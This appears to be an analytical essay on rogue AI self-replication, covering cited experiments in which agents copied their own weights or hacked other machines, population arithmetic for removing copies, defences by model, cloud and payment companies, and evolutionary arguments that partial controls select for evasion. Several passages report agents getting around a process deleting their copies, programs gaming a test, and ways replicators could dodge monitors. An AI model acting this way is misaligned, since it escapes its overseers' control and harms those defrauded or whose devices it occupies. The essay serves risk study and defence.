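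Many models no longer need to escape their developer's control. In 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* left escape out of its threshold for ARA because someone might leak or steal the weights. Today anyone can download a model that can copy itself, such as Qwen3.6 27B. A leading closed model would still have to get its weights out or, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* adds, recreate them.

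Researchers know least about whether agents could earn an income, because none of the main replication experiments required them to. In late 2025 METR observed that agents able to solve many hour-long programming problems still made "catastrophic errors" when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party. Running a small business is probably more like stocking a vending machine than solving a programming problem. By early 2026, enthusiasts were letting agents try prediction markets, odd jobs, job applications and digital tokens. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, reports that some of these attempts succeeded and many failed. It adds that results were hard to tell from hype, since one of the products on offer was a guide to making money with the agents.

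Computing power for a medium-sized model is cheap. Qwen3.6 27B needs one chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. UK AISI's 2025 tests showed that keeping a server is harder than renting one.

METR doubted that rogue replication was close mainly because a model would have to avoid being shut down. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, the model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 42 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about 30 minutes. In a deliberately aggressive projection, METR then estimated that by April 2026 OpenAI's models could succeed half the time on tasks that take 13 hours and 25 minutes. Most other ways of calculating this also gave less than 20 hours.

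METR thought that even an agent able to do tasks that take a human expert 20 hours would not be capable enough for rogue replication. An agent hiding from police and fraud investigators would need to carry out much more complex operations much more reliably. One task that METR expected to take an expert more than 20 hours was setting up a language model to keep running when hardware fails. A replicator that had to last for months would probably need to do something similar.

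That assessment covered the six months to spring 2026. METR had measured task length doubling every seven months over the long term and every four months more recently. At those rates, 2 hours and 42 minutes would grow to about 9 or 22 hours in a year, so current models may already have reached METR's upper bound. METR never claimed that a model above 20 hours could replicate and survive, but its reassurance no longer covers the models people are using.

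There is no public sign yet of replicators in large numbers. One online scenario, a variation on the forecast story *AI 2027*, imagines about 100,000 rogue AI systems operating by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027, after someone publishes the weights of a capable enough model. This was only one person's guess. Open-weight models could already copy themselves in Fudan's tests of December 2024, and by May 2026 some could break into another computer and copy themselves there. But Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had found no replicator completely out of control. Unless there are replicators that nobody has noticed, their absence so far suggests that installing a copy was not the main obstacle to replication in large numbers.

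### Three kinds of replicator

How easily people could cut off a replicator depends largely on how much data it has to copy. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, 5 trillion parameters would fill 10 terabytes. The H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 125 of them just to hold the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* puts the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so 125 would cost about $7,500 to $12,000 a day.

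Compressing the model would make it less expensive to run, and one installation can serve many agents at once. But cloud companies would probably notice an unknown customer who wanted that many chips, and a data centre's operator can switch the chips off. Watkins, an outside expert, told Live Science that self-replication was "not currently feasible" for something as powerful as Claude Mythos because it needs so many resources.

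Zhou and Freeman worry that small open-weight models could replicate on badly secured household devices. Such a replicator would not pay for computing or hold an account, and it would have "no centralized point to shut off". It would also be slow and not very capable, as Anthropic's experiment with TV boxes showed. To remove it, people would have to clean or disconnect a very large number of devices, many of whose owners would not know anything was wrong.

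An agent that rents its model has almost nothing to copy, but it depends on several companies at once.

| | Large model in a data centre | Small open-weight model on cheap devices | Agent that rents its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has to copy | Up to about 10 terabytes | Roughly 2 to 60 gigabytes | About 50 kilobytes of text |
| What it depends on | Many advanced chips, and the money or access to use them | A supply of badly secured devices | A server, a model provider and usually money |
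| Who could cut it off | Data-centre operators and cloud companies | Device owners, manufacturers and internet providers | Model providers, hosting companies and payment companies |
| Main difficulty for defenders | Keeping the weights secure in the first place | Reaching so many separate devices | Telling it apart from ordinary agents |

Some replicators would fall between these types. Qwen3.6 27B, for example, is too big for a TV box but needs only one good chip, so a copy could run on a rented server or somebody's gaming computer.

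### Agents that copy only text files

*Personality Self-Replicators* is about agents that rent their models. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became very popular in early 2026. All OpenClaw users run the same freely available software. Each agent differs from the others in a small set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that contain its personality and instructions.

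The writer imagines a user who tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud server before going to bed. The agent rents a server through her account, installs OpenClaw, copies its text files over and starts the program. By morning there are two agents with the same personality and aims. This is harmless as long as the user knows about the second agent and can turn it off. It would be more worrying if she stopped paying attention, or if the agent moved to a hosting service that no person or company controlled. One project had already promised such a service. The writer suspected that it was a cryptocurrency scam but thought a real service could appear within a year.

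An agent's files, including its history and to-do list, would probably be at most a millionth the size of a large model's weights. A home internet connection could upload them in about a second. The writer therefore expected this kind of replication to arrive before models that copy their own weights, and to do less harm. The writer thought the most likely harms were scams, spam and wasted computing power, and compared them to the harms from computer viruses, which cost people money, waste their time and damage their trust but do not threaten civilisation.

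The writer also thought that any model able to copy its weights would be advanced enough for an AI takeover to be a real risk. Palisade's results, published two months later, count against this. Qwen3.6 27B, a fairly small model that nobody regards as close to taking over the world, copied its own weights in a third of its attempts. The gap between the two kinds of replication may be much narrower than the post suggests.

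The company that supplies the model is well placed to stop these agents. A copy must send that company a request for every step it takes, and the request normally includes the agent's instructions. The company can check requests for signs of a replicating agent, refuse to answer and close the account. If 99% of a million copies used the same company's model, that company could stop 990,000 of them with one decision.

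The writer expected this to work only partially, because OpenClaw agents can use models from many providers. In March 2026, only the most capable models could run an agent reliably for long periods, so a few companies acting together could have stopped most replicators. That is less true now that the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones. Any hosting company can offer an open-weight model, which means many more companies would have to watch for replicating agents.

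Someone has to notice an agent before anyone can close its account. To a hosting company, an OpenClaw agent looks like any other small web program that sends requests to a language model. If it breaks no laws and pays its bills, nobody has much reason to look at it. The writer judged that shutting an agent down could range from simple to very difficult, and would be hardest if the agent used an open-weight model and a hosting service with no owner.

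The post also proposes testing whether an agent can open and fund an account at a hosting service that is hard to shut down, start itself there, and stay active for a week. Researchers could then measure how often agents with different personalities do this unasked, and whether any go on to make more copies. The week-long test would probably be the most useful, because existing experiments provide good evidence about installing copies but very little about keeping them running. RepliBench had already included agents that rent their model, and the post's writer later credited it with identifying the danger first.

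### How fast copies could multiply

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of devices carrying a small-model replicator to double in "days", but they don't say how many. If it doubles every three days, one copy would become 1,048,576 after 20 doublings, or 60 days.

Doubling every three days means growing by about 26% a day, since 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2. If people remove a fraction *r* of the copies each day, the number of copies changes each day by a factor of

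1.26 × (1 − *r*).

The number of copies stays constant when this factor equals 1, which happens when *r* is about 0.21. People would therefore have to remove about 21% of all copies every day to stop the population from growing. The average copy would then last a little under five days.

Small differences in the removal rate have very large effects:

| Share of copies removed each day | Copies after 60 days, starting from 1,000 |
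|---|---|
| 0% | About 1 billion |
| 10% | About 1.9 million |
| 15% | About 61,000 |
| 20% | About 1,600 |
| 25% | About 33 |
| 30% | Fewer than one |

Slowing a replicator down can be as useful as finding more of its copies. If the number of copies doubled every day, people would have to remove half of them daily to stop the total from growing. If it doubled once a week, removing just over 9% a day would be enough.

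Copies would also fail through their own mistakes. METR expected the agents of early 2026 to fail more than 20% of the time on programming tasks that take a person a day, unless they became significantly more reliable. If every copy had to complete one such task each day and any failure was fatal, mistakes alone would cancel out the growth of a population that otherwise doubled every three days. Most mistakes would not be fatal, since an agent can usually try again. Even so, an error rate that a company would tolerate in an office assistant could stop a population of copies from growing.

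### Why growth would level off

No population can keep doubling forever. At first, nearly every vulnerable device a copy finds is unoccupied. As copies occupy more of these devices, new copies take longer to find a free one.

Ecologists often describe this with *logistic growth*, in which growth slows in proportion to the share of places already taken. Suppose there are 2 million suitable devices, about as many as were in the Kimwolf network of hijacked devices at its peak. A population that started from one copy and initially doubled every three days would reach about 690,000 after 60 days, compared with just over a million if nothing slowed it down. After 90 days it would be just under 2 million, compared with more than a billion.

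Removing copies lowers the level at which the population settles. In the same model, removing about 11% of copies a day would hold the population at about one million, half of what it would otherwise reach. Eliminating the replicator would require removing more than 21% a day. A defence too weak to eliminate a replicator can therefore still greatly reduce the harm it does, as long as people keep it up.

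Copies that pay for their own computing would also be limited by how much they could earn. If a million copies of Qwen3.6 27B each rented a chip, the rent would come to between $24 million and $48 million a day, or roughly $9 billion to $18 billion a year. Sharing chips would lower the rent, but the copies would still be competing for work, and they would attract attention long before they numbered a million.

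The variation on *AI 2027* reaches a similar conclusion. In the story, rogue systems multiply until shortages make further growth difficult. The writer at first expected larger effects, but concluded that models of roughly human ability would need too much hardware to exceed a few million copies. A few million could still do great damage, particularly if many were committing fraud. In the scenario, governments cannot remove them all without closing most data centres, which would cost too much, so they go after the most harmful ones first.

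Some participants in the 2024 exchange between Ngo and his critics expected much the same. One thought rogue systems of about human ability might be hard to eliminate even with a concerted effort by governments, as hacker networks and insurgent groups have been. But he agreed that governments could limit the number of rogue systems and keep them away from most of the world's advanced chips.

### Defences and what each one removes

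Model providers can cut off only agents that access a model through them. A replicator running its own copy of the weights doesn't need a provider, so other companies would have to stop it.

Cloud companies can cut off computing power. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that they look for servers that send frequent requests to model providers and check them for signs of danger. Many ordinary businesses run servers like this, so the pattern is only a reason to look more closely. Companies could also check customers' identities before renting them powerful chips. A participant in the 2024 exchange had just rented three servers, each with eight H100s, without any identity check.

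Cloud companies may not want to find rogue AIs among their customers. In the fictional variation on *AI 2027*, a cloud company notices several accounts running unusually large workloads and realises that the customer may be an AI. The authorities would probably confiscate the system without compensation, so someone at the company secretly sells the model's weights instead of reporting it. Real companies also have an incentive not to report a paying customer, because they would lose the income. A government that wants such reports could require them by law or compensate companies for their losses.

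Payment controls can cut off an agent's access to both its server and its rented model, since most agents have to pay for both. Card companies can easily block an account. It is less clear what can be done about cryptocurrency, and *Personality Self-Replicators* leaves open how hard it would be to shut down a digital token completely. The post recommends that financial companies learn to recognise agents among their customers and decide when to ask for stronger proof of identity. These measures would not affect a replicator that ran on stolen computers and bought nothing.

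Security updates and better passwords would matter most against that kind of replicator. WannaCry exploited a single flaw to disrupt services in 150 countries, according to cleverhans, a research blog from the Toronto team. Fixing one flaw would not stop an adaptive worm like the team's.

Repairs would still slow an adaptive worm. If people secured half of all vulnerable devices, and copies then took twice as long to find each new one, the doubling time would rise from three days to six. People would then need to remove only about 11% of copies a day instead of 21%. The replicator would also have half as many devices to occupy. The main difficulty is that owners of cheap TV boxes rarely install updates, and some manufacturers do not provide any. Governments could require manufacturers to support their devices for longer, but that would do little for the millions already in people's homes.

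Monitoring network traffic works best against large models. Watkins told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's monitored network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. But a model with a few billion parameters is only about as large as a film or two, and nobody monitors most home networks. An agent made of text files would be too small to detect by the size of the transfer, so its regular requests to a model provider would be a better clue.

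Defenders could also use AI agents. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that people may need to release agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. Such agents could work at any hour and might find copies within minutes, which would help greatly if the average copy had to disappear in under five days. But sending them into other people's computers without permission would itself be hacking, and a mistake could damage healthy machines. It would be much safer for companies to run defensive agents on networks they already control.

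All these defences become harder to use as legitimate agents become more common. Many people will want agents that rent servers, pay for services and run for weeks at a time, with a responsible person in charge. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that it will become very difficult to tell acceptable agents from unacceptable ones. A company that blocked every suspicious agent would lose customers, while one that waited for proof of harm might give a replicator several weeks to spread. If each agent had a registered owner, the company could at least contact the owner before deciding whether to block the agent.

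### The record with ordinary worms and botnets

Worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) give some idea of how well people remove unwanted programs that spread. The WannaCry worm is a poor guide because it had a built-in off switch, which defenders cannot count on finding in another worm.

Emotet, a malicious program, is a more useful comparison because the authorities planned its removal. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in a coordinated operation. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that Emotet was spreading again within a year. The operation shows that governments can cooperate against a program that crosses borders, but that the program may return even after a large, successful action.

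An AI replicator could be harder to shut down than Emotet in some ways and easier in others. Emotet relied on servers that the police could find and seize, whereas a small model that copies its own weights from device to device might not need a central server. But an AI replicator has to run a language model or rent one. A single cheap device can run only a small model, and a group of them can run a larger one only slowly. An agent that rents its model needs an account with a provider, and defenders can ask that provider for help.

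Timing could be a greater problem. If copies doubled every three days, one surviving copy could become a million in two months. Yearly operations on the scale of the one against Emotet would leave a replicator plenty of time to recover, so companies and police forces would have to remove copies continuously, as email providers do with spam. The Emotet investigators could also arrest people, but if no one controlled a replicator any longer, investigators could only pursue its copies.

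## Whether selection defeats partial controls, and whether it can be directed

Some copies of an AI system will probably be harder to find or delete than others. If they pass on whatever makes them so, each clean-up leaves a larger proportion of hard-to-remove copies. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. Some evolutionary biologists expect this to happen with AI systems that people try and fail to eliminate. Their critics reply that people have directed selection for thousands of years by breeding animals.

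### What natural selection requires

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ, their differences must affect how many offspring they leave, and their offspring must inherit those differences. None of these conditions requires genes, so computer programs can meet them.

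Selection cannot act on exact copies, because they do not vary. Living cells always make some mistakes when they copy DNA, but a computer can check a file of weights and send it again if anything is wrong. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) points out that even programs built to evolve could in principle copy themselves perfectly if researchers set the error rate to zero. If a thousand identical agents run on a thousand servers and hosting companies delete half of them, the survivors were lucky, and their copies will be no harder to delete. Boudry and Friederich think most computer viruses multiply like this, without evolving.

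Agents that change their notes, instructions or weights can meet all three conditions. For example, one copy might record that a certain hosting company never checks its customers. Its own copies read the note, rent servers there, and last longer than the rest. What selection can change depends on what the copies pass on:

| What a copy passes on | Does it vary? | What selection could change |
|---|---|---|
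| Identical weights and scaffold | Almost never | Nothing within one family of copies |
| Notes | Yes | Where copies go and which methods they use |
| Rewritten instructions or code | Yes | Also the goals they work towards and how cautious they are |
| Retrained weights | Yes | Also their abilities and trained habits, such as refusing some requests |

An agent that installs a different model interrupts inheritance. When Claude Opus 4.6 set up a copy of Qwen in Palisade's tests, the new system could inherit only what Claude had written down for it, not Claude's skill at setting up copies.

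Selection can also act on a mixture of replicators that never change. If ten people release ten different replicators and hosting companies can remove nine of them, only the tenth will be left to use the available servers. Selection then stops until somebody releases another kind or the copies start to vary.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators assess whether an AI system can "become a lineage" by checking for five properties: the ability to start new copies, something lasting that copies inherit, a way for what they inherit to change, pressures that favour some versions over others, and access to outside tools and services. Most replication tests measure only the first property and part of the last, so a system could score well on them and still be unable to evolve.

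### The warning about evolvable AI

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI systems might soon meet all the conditions. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, uses that term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve.

Müller and colleagues contrast two scenarios. In a *breeder* scenario, people decide which systems reproduce and by what standard. In an *ecosystem* scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and those that are good at spreading become more common. They expect the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, which have evolved even in very simple digital systems.

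Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their most important claim for ARA, that imperfect containment of something that evolves is "bound to undermine its own efficiency" because it puts the strongest pressure on the organism to get around the control. They make an exception only for control that is "100% efficient".

Their main recommendation, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is therefore to keep the reproduction of AI systems under central human control that is "absolute and complete". They also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing what developers and markets reward so that deceptive systems do worse. But complete control is already impossible for open-weight models, and if every weaker control really did select for systems that defeat it, there would be little left to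 recommend.

Researchers disagree about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, is getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that the process is still selective breeding, because people chose the programming tests that decide which agents survive. He seems to be right, since none of those agents reproduces outside the experiment.

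In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite newer evidence, describing the Fudan experiments as self-replication without explicit prompting and Palisade's as "unauthorized self-copying". The second description is misleading, because Palisade's researchers had told the agents to break in and copy themselves. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that neither result came from evolution, but argue that systems with these abilities could start to evolve if they escaped.

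### A control that removes 99% of copies

Suppose a control removes 99% of ordinary copies in each round but only half of a rare variant, which makes up 1 in 10,000 copies at the start. For simplicity, suppose also that nothing copies itself between rounds. Starting from a million copies, the numbers fall like this:

| | Ordinary copies | Variant copies | Variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
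| After one round | About 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| After two rounds | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| After three rounds | 1 | About 12 | About 93% |

The control has removed all but about 13 of the million copies, but nearly all of those left are the variant, of which it removes only half each round. If copies triple between rounds, the ordinary ones still die out quickly, but the variant grows by half each round (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). After 23 rounds, the original 100 variant copies would become more than a million, and a control that once removed 99% of the population each round would remove only 50%.

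The same control would probably wipe out a small population. A population of 1,000 copies has about a 90% chance of containing no resistant variant. In that case, one round would leave about ten ordinary copies, and a second would probably leave none. So a control can miss some copies in each round and still succeed, but it has to wipe out the population before a resistant variant appears. The smallpox vaccine did not protect everyone who received it, but it protected enough people that the virus ran out of new hosts.

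Combining different controls also helps. Suppose hosting companies close accounts while payment companies freeze money, and 1 copy in 10,000 can evade each control. If the two kinds of evasion are unrelated, only 1 copy in 100 million can evade both, and a population of a million would probably contain none. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. The calculation fails if a single change defeats both controls, as when a copy moves to stolen computers and no longer needs an account or money.

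Evasion may also slow a replicator down, as resistance often does in bacteria. An agent that changes servers every day to avoid detection has to spend time and money on moving. If hiding cut the variant's growth between rounds from threefold to 1.8-fold, removing half of its copies each round would shrink its population by 10% a round, and it would die out too.

### Programs that evolved to pass a test

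The best evidence that real programs evolve around a control comes from Avida, a research platform in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for memory and processing time. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes this as actual Darwinian evolution rather than a simulation of it, because Avida's populations have heredity, variation and differences in reproductive success.

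Charles Ofria, one of Avida's designers, wanted to study how programs cope with frequent mutations without letting them become faster at copying themselves. He set the system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

Copying speeds levelled off, then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the programs the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

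Ofria changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random pattern as those in the main environment. This helped, but the programs kept getting faster. They now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and afterwards it could copy itself faster than its rivals. Ofria stopped the increase by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any program that was faster than its ancestors.

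These programs did not understand that they were being tested. Random errors produced a few that stopped during Ofria's test, which deleted their competitors. The case supports Müller and colleagues' claim that a partial control selects for ways around it. But it counts against the claim that only perfect control can work, because Ofria eventually succeeded by monitoring the programs in their normal environment instead of relying on a separate test.

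### What carries over to language-model agents

Any test that removes the systems that fail it will favour those that pass, including those that pass for the wrong reason, whether they are language models or Avida's programs. Ofria's remedy also carries over in principle, since a hosting company can watch an agent's behaviour for several weeks instead of checking it once at sign-up. But Ofria could see and delete every program in his experiment, and nobody can do that on the internet.

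Evolution by random error would be much slower for language-model agents than for Avida's programs, which are tiny and can go through thousands of generations in an experiment. An AI replicator that doubled every three days would go through only about 120 generations in a year. Random changes to a model's weights would also be unlikely to produce anything as useful as a better way to hide.

However, agents could also adapt deliberately, without waiting for random errors. An agent could find out why a hosting company deleted another copy, change its own methods, and pass the change on. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. Ordinary natural selection can be extremely slow when the better-adapted type starts out rare. Adaptation is faster if offspring inherit what their parents learned, and faster still if the system can also generate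 and choose its own variants. This order holds only when learning is effective enough, and the model does not measure how well real agents learn.

Deliberate change makes small populations less safe than the example above suggests. A thousand copies would probably contain no variant that arises by accident once in 10,000 copies. But if one copy in ten could work out how to evade the control, there would be about a hundred such variants. There is some evidence that agents can do this. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's shutdown job, several models got around the process that was removing their copies within a single run, without any evolution. The main replication experiments did not test whether copies would pass such a solution on.

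Agents could also share a solution with agents that are not their descendants. Boudry and Friederich argue that such sharing makes natural selection a less accurate description, because the lines of descent become tangled. That may be right, but sharing could still make controls fail sooner, just as drugs fail sooner because bacteria pass resistance genes to unrelated bacteria.

When agents pass on only notes, selection is limited because their models stay the same. If the developer trained the model to refuse fraud, selection can favour notes that avoid triggering a refusal, but it cannot remove the training. A replicator would have to retrain its weights or switch to a different model to get rid of the refusals.

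### Breeding and its limits

Domestication is the best evidence that people can direct selection. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, but for thousands of years people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so many breeds are gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. On that definition, today's AI models are domesticated, because developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Domestication does not make them safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

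Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. Breeders mostly selected for traits like milk and fur, which do not affect whether people can control the animal, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any human player without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it has no opportunity to escape. Boudry is more convincing when he argues more generally that becoming more capable does not by itself make a system inclined to resist people. Still, if a system acquired that inclination in some other way, its greater capability would make it harder to stop.

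Breeders can also choose the wrong measure. Researchers once used an evolutionary method to repair a faulty sorting program, and scored each candidate on whether its output was sorted. The method produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. Müller and colleagues argue in their reply to Boudry that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour in tests, which can easily miss rare disasters. If a model did something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of missing it.

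*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examined how much the quality of a safety test matters. Each simulated model held a set of "beliefs", each with a score on the test and a true value to the world. A belief was deceptive if it scored well but did harm. Models with better scores contributed more to the next generation.

When test scores were unrelated to true value, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% at the start to an average of about 35% at the end. When scores matched true value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. Stronger selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed where it settled. In a more elaborate version with mutations, Eicher found significant reductions in deception only when the evaluators improved and the test kept changing. The simulated beliefs are pairs of numbers, so the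 percentages are weak evidence about real models. But the result agrees with Ofria's experience that a fixed test works poorly for breeding, however strictly one applies it.

Müller and colleagues also recommend running evolving systems only in isolation and releasing them once people have tested and understood them. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) raises a similar doubt about this recommendation, because a system that had evolved to deceive might seem safe until its release.

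Once copies are reproducing without permission, people no longer control their breeding, but they can still influence which copies do well. Hosting companies could remove agents that have no registered owner. That would favour agents with real owners, but also agents with convincing false ones, so the companies would have to keep improving their checks. Rana and Singh suggest that developers record how each agent's instructions, memory and tools descend from earlier versions, and give agents digital signatures that the developers can cancel. A hosting company could then refuse any agent without a valid signature. This would help most before an escape and at companies that take part, since a replicator on stolen computers would not need to show a signature.

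A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still resemble pets in many ways, because their ancestors were pets. Replicators might similarly keep the habits that developers trained into them, especially if they never retrain their weights.

### "Natural selection favors AIs over humans"

In the best-known evolutionary argument about AI, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition among companies and armies is already enough for selection to act on AIs, even if no copies escape. He argued that these organisations will adopt whichever agents perform best and hand them more and more decisions, and he expects the most successful agents to deceive people and seek power. He adds that in nature, species that behave selfishly towards other species usually have the advantage.

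Boudry and Friederich object that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Even a breeder who always picks the gentlest puppy meets Lewontin's conditions, whereas selfishness tends to appear when nobody is choosing. The AI market could therefore meet the conditions without producing selfish AI. Competition can even make a technology safer, as it did with air travel, where customers and regulators punished airlines that had accidents. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are so obscure. Deception by AI is also harder to notice than a plane crash, since a company may never discover that its AI agent has deceived it.

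Another objection is that biologists call a trait "selfish" if it helps an individual to leave more descendants. Parental care is selfish in that sense, although parents really do care about their children. An AI system could likewise spread because it was honest and useful. Selection favours whatever spreads, and showing that this will be bad for people requires a further argument.

These are good reasons to think Hendrycks's argument is weak as a forecast about AI products, but much weaker reasons to think autonomous replicators would be harmless. Boudry and Friederich agree with him that superintelligent AI systems competing and reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger. Among replicators that commit fraud or run on stolen computers, the traits that help them spread would often be bad for people.

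Boudry still doubts that feral AI would mean the end of the world. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without either side winning. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with computer viruses is reasonable for early, clumsy replicators, but it is weaker for agents that can study a new defence and redesign themselves, because human programmers have mostly had to do that work for viruses.

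### A guard that has to succeed every time

One participant in an online discussion proposed building an AI system that would act like an immune system, supervising all other AI systems and preventing them from undergoing natural selection. People would have to build it on purpose, since selection would not favour it in the short term. It would also have to keep the same goal through all its updates. The participant conceded that a replicator normally has the advantage over a guard, because it has to win only once.

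The participant hoped that a guard with enough oversight could keep replication from ever starting. Its ability to do so indefinitely would depend on how well an AI system can predict or control its own future innovations, which nobody knows.

The guard could miss some escapes and still succeed, though, unless a single escape were irreversible. An escaped replicator starts as one copy, and partial controls work best against small populations. Similarly, people's immune systems often miss an infection at first and clear it later. The guard would have to find escaped copies before they became numerous or learned to avoid it, which is difficult.

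The guard's reach is a bigger problem. To supervise every AI system, it would need access to every computer that can run one, including those owned by rival governments and by people who object. A fault in the guard would affect all those computers at once, and a replicator that evaded it could spread everywhere. Separate monitors at hosting, payment and model companies would cover fewer computers, but a replicator that depended on those companies would probably need several different changes to evade all the monitors.
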